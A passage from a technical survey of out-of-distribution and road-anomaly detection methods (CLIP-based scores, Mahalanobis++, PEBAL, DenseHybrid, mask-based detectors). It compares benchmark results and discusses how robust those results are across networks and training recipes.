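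The method tries many combinations of layers and picks the one whose scores on unlabelled familiar images have the lowest entropy, meaning they fall into a narrow range. It lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. Nearly all the improvement came from Textures (57.3% to 25.5%) and iNaturalist, while the FPR95 on SUN rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The criterion seems weak in principle, since a score that was the same for every image would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. *CLASP* (2026) continues this work on layer selection.

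A stronger result comes from Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their detector starts with NegLabel's text features for the known classes and negative words, then adjusts them as test images arrive:

1. If NegLabel is confident that an image is familiar, the detector moves the features for the known classes to fit it better.
2. If NegLabel is confident that the image is unfamiliar, the detector adjusts the features for the negative words.
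3. If NegLabel is unsure, the detector changes nothing.

It then scores the image by applying NegLabel's formula to the adjusted features. The table compares the ImageNet results, all obtained with the same size of CLIP model.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 69.1% | 0.836 |
| MCM | 42.7% | 0.908 |
| MCM averaged over layers | 30.7% | 0.935 |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 0.942 |
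| Adjusted on the test stream | 12.8% | 0.978 |

Hu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. The best class representatives are combinations of image features, so a text feature that lies partly outside the space those image features span is some distance from the best choice. The theorem is correct but may explain little of the improvement. This CLIP model's features have 512 dimensions, and tens of thousands of photographs would normally span all of them, leaving no part of a text feature outside. Any part that did lie outside would add nothing to the products with image features from which the detector computes its score. Text and image features can still occupy different regions of the same space, which would justify adjusting them.

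The 12.8% also looks suspiciously good. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet objects in many Places and Textures images and in a few of the plant images. If all those images scored like ordinary ImageNet images, even a perfect detector would have an average FPR95 of about 21% across the four sets. Rejecting some of them is reasonable, since a photograph of a kitchen with a plate on the table is mainly a photograph of a kitchen. But a detector that adapts to a stream full of scenery can also learn what scenery looks like, and it couldn't learn this way from a single odd object in a year of driving.

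### When distance works

The Mahalanobis distance worked well on the transformers that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned but poorly on CLIP. Ming and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.731 when they applied it to CLIP's image features without fine-tuning the model.

Training with labels pulls the images of each class together, creating the compact clusters that distance-based detection relies on. Self-supervised networks such as DINO and its successor DINOv2 train without labels, mainly by learning to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture, so two dogs may end up far apart because of their pose or background. An unfamiliar animal can then lie within the normal spread of "dog". Fort and colleagues saw something similar in a transformer that had been pretrained with labels but not yet trained on CIFAR-100. Its features separated the known classes from each other,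 but distances between them did not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report relatively high error rates for DINOv2, but they used a confidence score, so their results are little evidence of how well distances would work.

Fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers on NINCO, the test set checked to exclude ImageNet objects. SwinV2-B was more accurate as a classifier (87.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance was higher (58.2% against 31.3%).

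They traced this to the length of the feature vectors. If features followed a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, the vectors within a class would all have nearly the same length. SwinV2-B's lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. As a result, the detector treats short vectors as familiar whatever the image shows. Suppose a class has its mean at (4, 0) and the shared variance is 25 in each direction. An unfamiliar image at (2, 3) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 13/25 = 0.52, less than the average of 2 for members of the class, although it points 56° away from the mean. Plain black images tend to produce short vectors, which explains why the detector had accepted them in the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

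Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. Over 44 ImageNet models and five test sets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM and 52.7% for MSP. ASH, the best detector on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, averaged 90.7%. Normalisation worsened detection on three models, two of which were transformers whose vector lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. Müller and Hein also repeated the 17 tests with simple artificial images on three models, and the normalised distance passed all of them, whereas the plain distance had failed 5, 10 and 14.

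Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat the plain and normalised versions as two settings of one dial:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

The features are unchanged at β = 0 and all have length 1 at β = 1. To find out when the distance works, the researchers measured two properties of the familiar features. One is the local intrinsic dimension m, roughly the number of directions in which features vary around a typical point. The other is the slope s of the logarithm of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that some directions have very little variance, and the Mahalanobis distance weights deviations in those directions very heavily. Across models, detection tended to be better when the product m·|s| was lower, so a small value of one can make up for a large value of the other.

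The product is less convincing as a way to choose β. For each model, Janiak and colleagues pick the β at the product's most pronounced turning point, usually a maximum, even though lower values of the product were better across models. They acknowledge that a pattern between models need not identify the best β within one. Averaged over 12 transformers, FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β, so most of these models had little to gain. The study also found that relative Mahalanobis helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its background score cancels variation that is unusual for the data set as a whole but irrelevant to the class.

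### When the pretraining data are vast or secret

Ming and colleagues count an image as out-of-distribution if its class is not on the task's list, even if the model saw that class in pretraining. This definition suits a system that should reject anything outside its list. But it changes what the benchmark measures, because a CLIP detector may reject a zebra after learning to recognize zebras in pretraining. That result is little evidence of how the detector would handle objects absent from its pretraining data.

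Pretraining data can contain the test images as well as their classes. SSB-hard, one of the two datasets in OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet, comes from ImageNet-21K, and so does ImageNet-OOD. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may therefore have trained on the test images, with their correct labels. Many of the best models in Müller and Hein's comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For the largest ConvNeXtV2, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ on NINCO was 18.4% with this pretraining and 43.0% without it. NINCO's photographs come from several sources, so reused images are unlikely to explain the whole difference, but many of its classes could have appeared in ImageNet-21K.

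Researchers can look up ImageNet-21K's categories and remove any overlap with the test data, but they can't do this for CLIP because OpenAI did not release its 400 million training pairs. Müller and Hein note that other strong models may also have been pretrained on private data. The undisclosed data could include public photographs from sites such as iNaturalist.

Tests based on dates, such as the DNA benchmark or the newly uploaded pictures in Fishyscapes Web, avoid some of the overlap between pretraining and test data. New uploads rule out reused images, but most show kinds of object that have been on the web for years. To rule out known classes as well, a developer would need objects that did not exist when pretraining ended, and would need to know that date.

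## Anomaly segmentation on real photographs, 2021–2026

Most anomalies in Fishyscapes are pasted into the picture, and the real photographs in its Lost and Found validation set contain only seven kinds of object in twelve places. In 2021, Chan and colleagues published SegmentMeIfYouCan, a more varied benchmark that uses only real photographs.

### Two sets of photographs

RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene. They show 26 types of object that fit no Cityscapes class, and these objects can appear anywhere in the picture. The organisers started with the 60 photographs on which Lis and colleagues had tested resynthesis, then removed poor images, corrected labels and added 68 new photographs.

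RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs from Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow. They show 31 types of object on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The evaluation ignores everything outside the road. Any object surrounded by drivable surface counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is familiar, so labelling doesn't require deciding whether a rickshaw is a kind of car. All the obstacles the organisers chose are also anomalies, so a detector of unfamiliar objects isn't at a disadvantage. The organisers excluded another 85 photographs, taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, from their experiments because these look too different from the training data.

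Anyone can download the images, but the organisers keep the labels private and score the predictions that developers submit. This protects less against overfitting than Fishyscapes does, where developers never see the test images. RoadAnomaly21 has only 100 photographs, so a developer could look through them and adjust a detector by eye. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may still overfit to the benchmark.

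### A score for each object

Pixel metrics favour large objects, so SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores connected regions. For a true object k, let P be all the predicted regions that touch it and A the pixels of all the other true objects. The adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

If one predicted region of 200 pixels covers two 99-pixel objects and the two-pixel gap between them, the ordinary intersection over union is 99/200 = 0.495 for each object, and both count as missed at a threshold of 0.5. The adjusted version removes the other object's 99 pixels from the denominator, which gives 99/101 = 0.98. Chan and colleagues prefer the adjusted version because, for driving, identifying which parts of the road are blocked matters more than counting the objects.

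False alarms have their own test. A predicted region is a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on any true object is at or below a threshold τ. The region in the example has a share of 198/200, so it passes. With TP objects found, FN objects missed and FP false regions, the per-object score is

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark averages this over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75, using the same τ for objects and predicted regions.

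To turn a detector's scores into regions, the organisers choose the threshold with the highest pixel-level F1 on the test labels. They then discard regions smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 on RoadObstacle21, sizes based on the smallest true objects. A detector in a deployed car has no such labels, so it would probably do worse than it does on the benchmark. Developers can also submit their own regions.

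The table gives some of the first results in percent. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged, as it is throughout this section.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21, AP | FPR95 | Per-object F1 | RoadObstacle21, AP | FPR95 | Per-object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 87.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
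| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 63.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Flow on features | 37.5 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

The flow on features did especially badly on RoadObstacle21. Its AP was 0.8%, close to the 0.3% that random scores would get, and at τ = 0.25 it produced nearly 11,000 false regions in 327 photographs. Chan and colleagues attribute this to road surfaces that differ from those in Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues had also seen false alarms in unfamiliar places on Lost and Found. The RoadObstacle21 result strengthens the suspicion that some detectors respond more to new places than to new objects.

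The per-object scores are much lower than the AP values. At τ = 0.5, MSP found 29 of the 262 objects in RoadAnomaly21 and produced 714 false regions. Even the best detector, maximised entropy, missed 115 objects and produced 421 false regions, about four per photograph.

### Standardising the largest logit

Max logit flags a pixel when its largest logit is low. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, found that the usual size of this logit depends heavily on the predicted class. Suppose the top logit averages 14 for pixels labelled "road" and 8 for pixels labelled "train", with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A dog labelled "road" with a logit of 10 then looks more familiar than an ordinary train with a logit of 8. Their detector, SML, measures each pixel against its predicted class:

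S(x) = (L(x) − μ_c) / σ_c

L(x) is the largest logit, c is the predicted class, and μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit for that class on the training images. The dog now scores −2 and the train 0, where a low score means "unfamiliar".

SML then corrects two kinds of false alarm:

1. Pixels on the border between two predicted classes tend to have low logits even in ordinary scenes. SML replaces their scores with the average of neighbouring pixels away from the border, working inwards from the edges of the border zone in four rounds.
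2. Isolated pixels may also differ from their surroundings. SML smooths the whole map with a filter that samples pixels six apart, so that it covers a wide area at little cost.

On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, standardising the max logits raised AP from 18.8% to 27.6% and lowered FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%. Adding the two corrections raised AP to 36.6% but lowered FPR95 by only about one point. When Jung and colleagues applied the corrections to unstandardised max logits, detection got worse, presumably because the logits of neighbouring pixels from different classes are not on the same scale.

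SML needs no retraining and no outlier training data. Its gains were smaller on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 photographs from Lis and colleagues. AP rose only from 24.4% to 25.8% there, although FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 49.7%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing could erase very small obstacles and that SML depends on how a particular network's logits are distributed.

### Maximising entropy on unrelated photographs

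*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) introduced the best detector in the first SegmentMeIfYouCan results. The detector adapts Outlier Exposure to pixels. Its outliers are whole images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, after removing every image that shows a Cityscapes class. In each pass over the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, the network also trains on 297 of the remaining 46,751 COCO images. It learns to give uniform class probabilities to every pixel in them, and the softmax entropy is the OOD score. Later detectors train instead on street scenes with single objects pasted in.

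Four training passes raised AP from 46% to 76% on the original Lost and Found test images and lowered mIoU on Cityscapes only from 90% to 89%. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk found the void regions of Cityscapes too uniform to serve as outliers. The void classifier's poor results in the table above are consistent with this, but SynBoost also trained on void regions and did much better.

Their second step removes false alarms region by region. For each connected region whose entropy exceeds a threshold t, a logistic regression uses the region's size and shape, and the mean and variance of several uncertainty measures, to predict whether it touches a real obstacle. The table shows the number of errors on the Lost and Found test images, with entropy scaled to between 0 and 1. A region counts as correct if even one of its pixels lies on an obstacle.

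| Method | False regions | Missed obstacles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, t = 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Ordinary network and region classifier, t = 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Outlier training, t = 0.3 | 8,068 | 191 | 8,259 |
| Outlier training and region classifier, t = 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk report a 52% reduction in errors, from 1,242 to 598. Most of the reduction comes from the region classifier, which removes false alarms. With it, the ordinary network already gets down to 714 errors. But the classifier also discarded 117 correctly detected obstacles, and in a car those misses could matter more than the false alarms it removed. It was trained on other regions from the same test set, with similar streets and obstacles, so it may not work as well in a new city.

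### PEBAL: an extra class with a variable penalty

*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces PEBAL, a method that cuts objects out of COCO images and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes, so each training image contains both familiar and unfamiliar pixels. Tian, Liu and colleagues object to training on whole COCO photographs because these contain no ordinary street around the outlier. Training updates only the last block of the segmentation network.

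PEBAL adds an "abstain" class to the known classes. If the correct class has probability p_y and the abstain class has probability p_a, the main loss is

−log(p_y + p_a / a)

A large penalty a makes abstaining nearly worthless. Earlier abstention methods used the same penalty everywhere, but PEBAL computes it for each pixel from the energy E of the known classes' logits:

a = E²

Familiar pixels usually have strongly negative energy. With p_y = 0.2 and p_a = 0.8, an energy of −12 gives a pixel a penalty of 144 and a loss of 1.58, while an energy of −2 gives a penalty of 4 and a loss of 0.92. Abstaining therefore incurs a smaller loss where the known classes have weak support.

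Another part of the loss pushes the energy of familiar pixels below −12 and that of pasted pixels above −6. Two smaller terms make the energies of neighbouring pixels more similar and keep the energies small. At test time PEBAL does not use the abstain class. Its score is the smoothed energy, and a high value means the pixel is unfamiliar.

On the Lost and Found test images, combining the energy loss with a fixed abstention penalty worked better than using either alone, although all three versions were fairly close in AP. AP was 70.2% with the energy loss alone, 72.7% with the penalty alone and 77.2% with both. FPR95 was 8.9%, 3.8% and 1.2%, respectively.

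The choice of pasted objects mattered little. Tian and colleagues trained with one COCO class at a time, including objects unlikely to appear on a road, such as dining tables, and averaged 53.6% AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Training with three quarters of the classes raised this to 57.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the variety of outliers mattered more for image classifiers. A possible reason is that small road hazards are easier to separate from their background than one kind of photograph is from another. The seams around pasted objects can't fully explain the result, because Lost and Found contains no pasted objects.

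### DenseHybrid: two scores that fail differently

A network trained to recognise outliers may fail on objects unlike its training outliers, while an energy score may fail when an unfamiliar object happens to produce high logits. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, combine the two. Their network has an extra output that estimates the probability P_out(x) that a pixel belongs to an outlier, and the score is

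s(x) = log P_out(x) − log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

where z_k are the logits of the known classes. A high value means "unfamiliar". The second term, with its minus sign, is the energy.

Suppose an ordinary road pixel has P_out = 0.01 and a log-sum of 12, so it scores −16.6. A pixel on an unfamiliar object with the same P_out but a log-sum of only 6 scores −10.6 and still ranks as more anomalous, even though the extra output fails to detect the object. If the extra output did detect it, with P_out = 0.5, the score would rise to −6.7.

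Training pastes objects from ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, into street photographs. The loss raises P_out and lowers the sum of exponentials on the pasted pixels. Grcić and colleagues describe that sum as an unnormalised density of the input, but because training lowers it on outliers, it is also a learned outlier score. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, P_out alone had an AP of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. The sum alone had an AP of 60.5% and an FPR95 of 7.4%, and the combination had 63.8% and 6.1%, so most of the performance comes from the sum.

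DenseHybrid reached an AP of 78.0% and an FPR95 of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly21, and 87.1% and 0.2% on RoadObstacle21. Grcić and colleagues say that it outperforms contemporary approaches by a wide margin on both. Their table omits maximised entropy, which had a higher AP on RoadAnomaly21 (85.5%) and a slightly lower AP on RoadObstacle21 (85.1%), though DenseHybrid had the lower FPR95 on both. For these tests, DenseHybrid's network was also trained on street scenes from Mapillary Vistas and WildDash 2, which should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar roads regardless of the anomaly score used.

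### The same detector on another network

The table compares detectors on two versions of DeepLabv3+, one with a WideResNet38 backbone and one with a ResNet101 backbone. Values are in percent. "L&F" is the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, and "RoadAnomaly" is the older set of 60 photographs. All figures come from Tian and colleagues except DenseHybrid's, which come from its developers.

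| Detector | Network | Training outliers | L&F, AP | L&F, FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP | RoadAnomaly, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | WideResNet38 | None | 4.6 | 40.6 | 15.7 | 71.4 |
| MSP | ResNet101 | None | 6.0 | 45.6 | 20.6 | 68.4 |
| Max logit | WideResNet38 | None | 14.6 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 70.5 |
| Max logit | ResNet101 | None | 18.8 | 38.1 | 24.4 | 64.9 |
| SML | WideResNet38 | None | 22.7 | 33.5 | 17.5 | 70.7 |
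| SML | ResNet101 | None | 36.6 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 49.7 |
| SynBoost | WideResNet38 | Void regions | 60.6 | 31.0 | 38.2 | 64.8 |
| SynBoost | ResNet101 | Void regions | 41.0 | 34.5 | 41.8 | 59.7 |
| Maximised entropy | WideResNet38 | Whole COCO images | 41.3 | 37.7 | – | – |
| PEBAL | WideResNet38 | Pasted COCO objects | 58.8 | 4.8 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| PEBAL | ResNet101 | Pasted COCO objects | 59.8 | 6.5 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
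| DenseHybrid | WideResNet38 | Pasted ADE20K objects | 63.8 | 6.1 | – | – |

Changing only the network raised PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly by 17 points, a gain as large as that from some new methods. SML beat max logit on RoadAnomaly with the ResNet101 but fell slightly behind it with the WideResNet38. On the original Lost and Found test images, SML did far worse than max logit, with an AP of 25.9% against 65.5%. Tian and colleagues suggest that standardising the scores for each class is a disadvantage there because nearly every familiar pixel belongs to the road.

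Tian and colleagues chose the checkpoints for their detector, PEBAL, using the Fishyscapes validation images, which probably raises its scores on those images. On the hidden Lost and Found test images, PEBAL had an AP of 44.2% and an FPR95 of 7.6%, and DenseHybrid had 43.9% and 6.2%. SynBoost's AP was almost the same at 43.2%, but its FPR95 was 15.8%. On this test, the newer detectors therefore improved on SynBoost mainly by detecting the hardest anomalies with fewer false alarms.

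### What false alarms do to the rest of the picture

An anomaly detector with a high FPR95 can make segmentation of ordinary street scenes much worse. Jung and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, then applied it to ordinary Cityscapes scenes and treated every flagged pixel as unknown. The network's mIoU was 80.3% without a detector. It fell to 19.2% with MSP, 26.2% with max logit and 68.7% with SML.

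Grcić and colleagues measured the same loss of accuracy in scenes that do contain anomalies. Their open-mIoU counts a pixel from a known class as an error if the detector flags it, and an anomalous pixel as an error if it keeps a known label. With a perfect detector, open-mIoU would equal the usual mIoU. They used the simulated streets of StreetHazards because these have labels for every known class as well as for the anomalies. They set the detection threshold on one simulated town and tested on another, as a deployed system would require. The score fell from 65.0% mIoU to 35.1% open-mIoU with MSP, and from 63.0% to 45.8% with DenseHybrid.

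### Networks that predict masks

The detectors above score every pixel separately and need smoothing to remove specks. Mask2Former, a segmentation network that Cheng and others introduced in 2021, divides the work differently. It has a fixed number of queries, typically a hundred, which are learned vectors that each come to represent one region of the image. Query i produces two outputs:

- a mask m_i(x) between 0 and 1 for each pixel x, which is high where the pixel belongs to the region
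- class probabilities p_i(k) for the whole region, including one for "no object"

The network combines them into a score for each known class k at each pixel:

S_k(x) = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i(x)

These per-pixel class scores don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be low if no query with a confident known class covers the pixel. An ordinary softmax doesn't allow this.

This design reduces scattered false alarms because the pixels in a region share one class decision. A Cityscapes photograph has about two million pixels, and a network that classifies each one separately will be unsure about some patches of ordinary road, such as a stain or a shadow. If one mask covers the whole road, the stain shares its confident "road" probability and stands out only if the mask has a hole there. But a single wrong decision can make the model miss a whole object. If a query's mask covers a sheep and the query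 confidently labels it "person", every pixel of the sheep gets a low anomaly score.

RbA ("rejected by all"), which Nayal and others published in 2023, treats each class score as a vote that the pixel is familiar:

RbA(x) = −Σ_k tanh(S_k(x))

The function tanh limits how much any one class can contribute. Mask2Anomaly, by Rai and others in the same year, uses only the strongest class:

A(x) = 1 − max_k S_k(x)

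For both, a high value means "unfamiliar". The table shows the difference for three invented pixels.

| Pixel | Class scores | RbA | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | Road 0.95 | −0.74 | 0.05 |
| Either wall or fence | Wall 0.50, fence 0.45 | −0.88 | 0.50 |
| Box that no confident mask covers | Road 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

Both methods give the box the highest anomaly score. Mask2Anomaly also gives a raised score to the pixel that could be wall or fence, the same problem that MSP had with similar dog breeds. RbA avoids this by adding the class scores together, so a pixel that matches two known classes gets a low anomaly score.

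UNO, which Delić, Grcić and Šegvić proposed in 2024, adds an outlier class to the list and trains it with pasted objects. It scores each query by the probability of that class minus the largest probability of a known class, then spreads the result over the query's mask:

UNO(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · (p_i(outlier) − max_k p_i(k))

A high value again means "unfamiliar". Like DenseHybrid, UNO combines direct recognition of outliers with a lack of support for the known classes, but it does so for whole regions.

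These detectors are hard to compare directly with PEBAL or SynBoost, because any lead may come partly from the mask-based network, not only from the score. PEBAL gained 17 points from a change of network, which suggests that the network's contribution could be large. The older RoadAnomaly set has only 60 photographs, and its labels are public, so a difference of a few points there is weak evidence of progress.

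### Pretrained features, diffusion and text

Other researchers returned to measuring distances between features. cDNP, by Galesso, Argus and Brox, compares each patch of an image with its nearest neighbours among the training features, as one of the early Fishyscapes detectors did. But it takes the features from a transformer and combines the distance with the segmentation network's uncertainty. DOoD, from Galesso and others in 2024, instead trains a small diffusion model to remove noise from the features of familiar scenes, and treats features that the model handles poorly as unfamiliar. Working on features avoids the comparisons of pixel colours that had misled the reconstruction methods.

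OodDINO (2025) first looks for whole unfamiliar objects, then uses the regions it finds to set different thresholds for the pixel scores in different parts of the image. A pixel inside a suspicious region can then be flagged at a score that would be too low on empty road.

Detectors from 2026 add knowledge of roads and language. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP and shows its anomaly maps beside those of RbA and two other detectors on images from Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and the older RoadAnomaly set. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) links visual features to language, while *LARAD* (2026) uses the layout of the scene. Layout could help reduce false alarms in the sky or on buildings, which matter less for driving than an object in the car's lane. But if a detector relies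 on locating the road, any error in that step will affect its results.

### New places, bad weather and video

ISSU, a data set that Laskar and others presented in 2025, tests anomaly detection when the street, camera or lighting may also be new. It contains images of cluttered real streets and labels both the known classes and the anomalies, so researchers can check whether a detector has found the object or merely reacted to the street. Because it has its own training images, researchers can test the same method on familiar and unfamiliar streets. Other parts of the data vary the camera and lighting, and some test images come from videos.

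Laskar and others found that current detectors had particular trouble with new surroundings and with very small and very large objects. The flow on features had the same trouble with new surroundings on RoadObstacle21. Large objects are difficult for a different reason than small ones, because a detector can find the edge of a large unfamiliar vehicle and still mistake its broad, smooth side for a wall or a truck.

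The BRAVO challenge of 2024 tested the general reliability of segmentation networks. Its images include real scenes in bad weather, photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan, and Cityscapes scenes with artificial rain, lens flare or added objects. The challenge ranks entries by the harmonic mean of two scores, one for the quality of the ordinary segmentation and its confidence, and one for the detection of unfamiliar objects. This mean stays low if either score is poor. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, give 0.32, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The organisers stressed the value of large-scale pretraining and simple designs, and a winning entry used DINOv2. Like PEBAL's results on two networks, this suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as the anomaly score.

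### Distance and speed

Distant obstacles look smaller in the image, but the car needs to detect them early. Grcić and colleagues measured detection at different distances on the original Lost and Found images, which come with depth information. The table gives AP and then FPR95, in percent.

| Detector | 5–10 m | 25–30 m | 45–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.7, 16.4 | 29.0, 41.3 | 33.7, 45.3 |
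| Max logit | 76.1, 5.4 | 72.6, 9.5 | 73.9, 11.0 |
| SynBoost | 93.7, 0.2 | 65.6, 18.8 | 53.3, 29.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 90.7, 0.3 | 89.5, 1.4 | 82.1, 6.3 |

SynBoost was the best detector between 5 and 10 metres, but beyond 25 metres its AP was lower than even max logit's. It compares the photograph with an image generated from the predicted labels, and a distant obstacle may be too small to leave a clear difference between the two. DenseHybrid's results worsened much less with distance, although its FPR95 was still about twenty times higher at the greatest distance than at the shortest. Errors in the depth data prevented tests beyond 50 metres, a distance that a car at 130 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds.

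The newer detectors are also much faster. Grcić and colleagues measured processing times on an Nvidia RTX 3090 with two-megapixel images. A light segmentation network took 60.9 milliseconds alone, 63.7 with DenseHybrid and 75.4 with SML, while SynBoost took 1,056. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 metres in the time DenseHybrid takes and almost 15 metres in the time SynBoost takes.

Such times depend heavily on the code and the underlying network. On the same model of graphics card, Tian and colleagues measured 1.95 seconds for SynBoost, nearly twice as long, and 0.55 seconds for PEBAL. On an older card, Chan and colleagues needed 1.2 seconds per image for MSP, 16.7 for ODIN and 63.6 for the Mahalanobis distance, all with the same segmentation network. The Mahalanobis distance is quick to compute for an image classifier, which does so once per image, but a segmentation network has to compare every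 pixel's features with every class.

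## Whether rankings hold for other training recipes and other kinds of image, 2025–2026

Most of the ImageNet rankings above come from a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way. PEBAL's results on street scenes depended heavily on the network, so a detector that leads on one network may not lead on another. Several recent studies reran the same detectors with different training recipes, networks or kinds of image.

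### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the ResNet-50 design and the ImageNet training images and varied only the training. They compared 56 finished models:

- the original baseline
- 15 models from adversarial training, with alterations of different sizes
- 22 models trained with altered or mixed copies of the images
- 7 models with contrastive or self-supervised pretraining
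- 10 models from newer recipes designed for high accuracy
- 1 model whose spatial filters keep their random starting weights

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each model. The unfamiliar images came from OpenOOD's near- and far-OOD sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and NINCO's simple artificial images. They retuned the detectors' settings for every model, so a poor result can't be explained just by default settings that suited the baseline. The table gives some of the averages over all detectors and test sets, from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

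| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one of the strongest settings | 54.6% | 0.706 |
| Baseline | 76.2% | 0.891 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| A2, a newer recipe | 79.9% | 0.867 |
| TorchVision 2, another newer recipe | 80.9% | 0.743 |

Detection improves with accuracy up to the baseline and then tends to get worse. The rank correlation between the two is 0.38 below the baseline but only −0.08 above it, so high accuracy is not harmful in itself, but it is almost useless for predicting how well detectors will work. AugMix and MixUp reach the same accuracy, yet their mean AUROCs differ by 0.056.

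MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both and adds label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training compresses the features, pushes more of them close to zero and narrows the range of the largest logits. This makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

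This hurts detectors that depend on unusually large features. ReAct, ASH and SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales features without pruning them, did best or nearly best on the baseline model, but their results varied widely across the others. DICE and GradNorm also did better on the baseline, with weaker results overall. Developers had probably fitted these methods to the standard ResNet-50 unintentionally. Despite this variation, SCALE had the best mean rank over the 56 models, 5.15 out of 21.

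GRAM, which checks whether correlations between features at several layers stay within the range seen on training images, was steadier. Its mean rank was 6.54, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7% lower than on the baseline. The drop was 2.2% for fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

In an analysis of variance, the kind of unfamiliar image accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of model for 10% and the choice of detector for 7%. Another 21% comes from the pairing of model and detector, because a detector can do better or worse on a particular model than the averages for either would predict. A leaderboard based on one model can't measure this effect. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every combination performs poorly, raises the pairing's share to about a third.

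Krumpl and colleagues also re-examined whether detectors merely find images that the classifier gets wrong. The table gives average AUROCs over the 56 models.

| Detector | Correct against misclassified familiar images | Correct familiar against OOD | Misclassified familiar against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

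GRAM separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier labels the familiar ones correctly, which is what Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had asked for. But it is no better than chance at flagging the classifier's mistakes, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is still the better choice for a developer who wants to catch wrong labels. The last two columns include easy images such as handwritten digits, so the results there are better than any of the three would achieve on near-OOD images alone.

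### Convolutional networks and transformers

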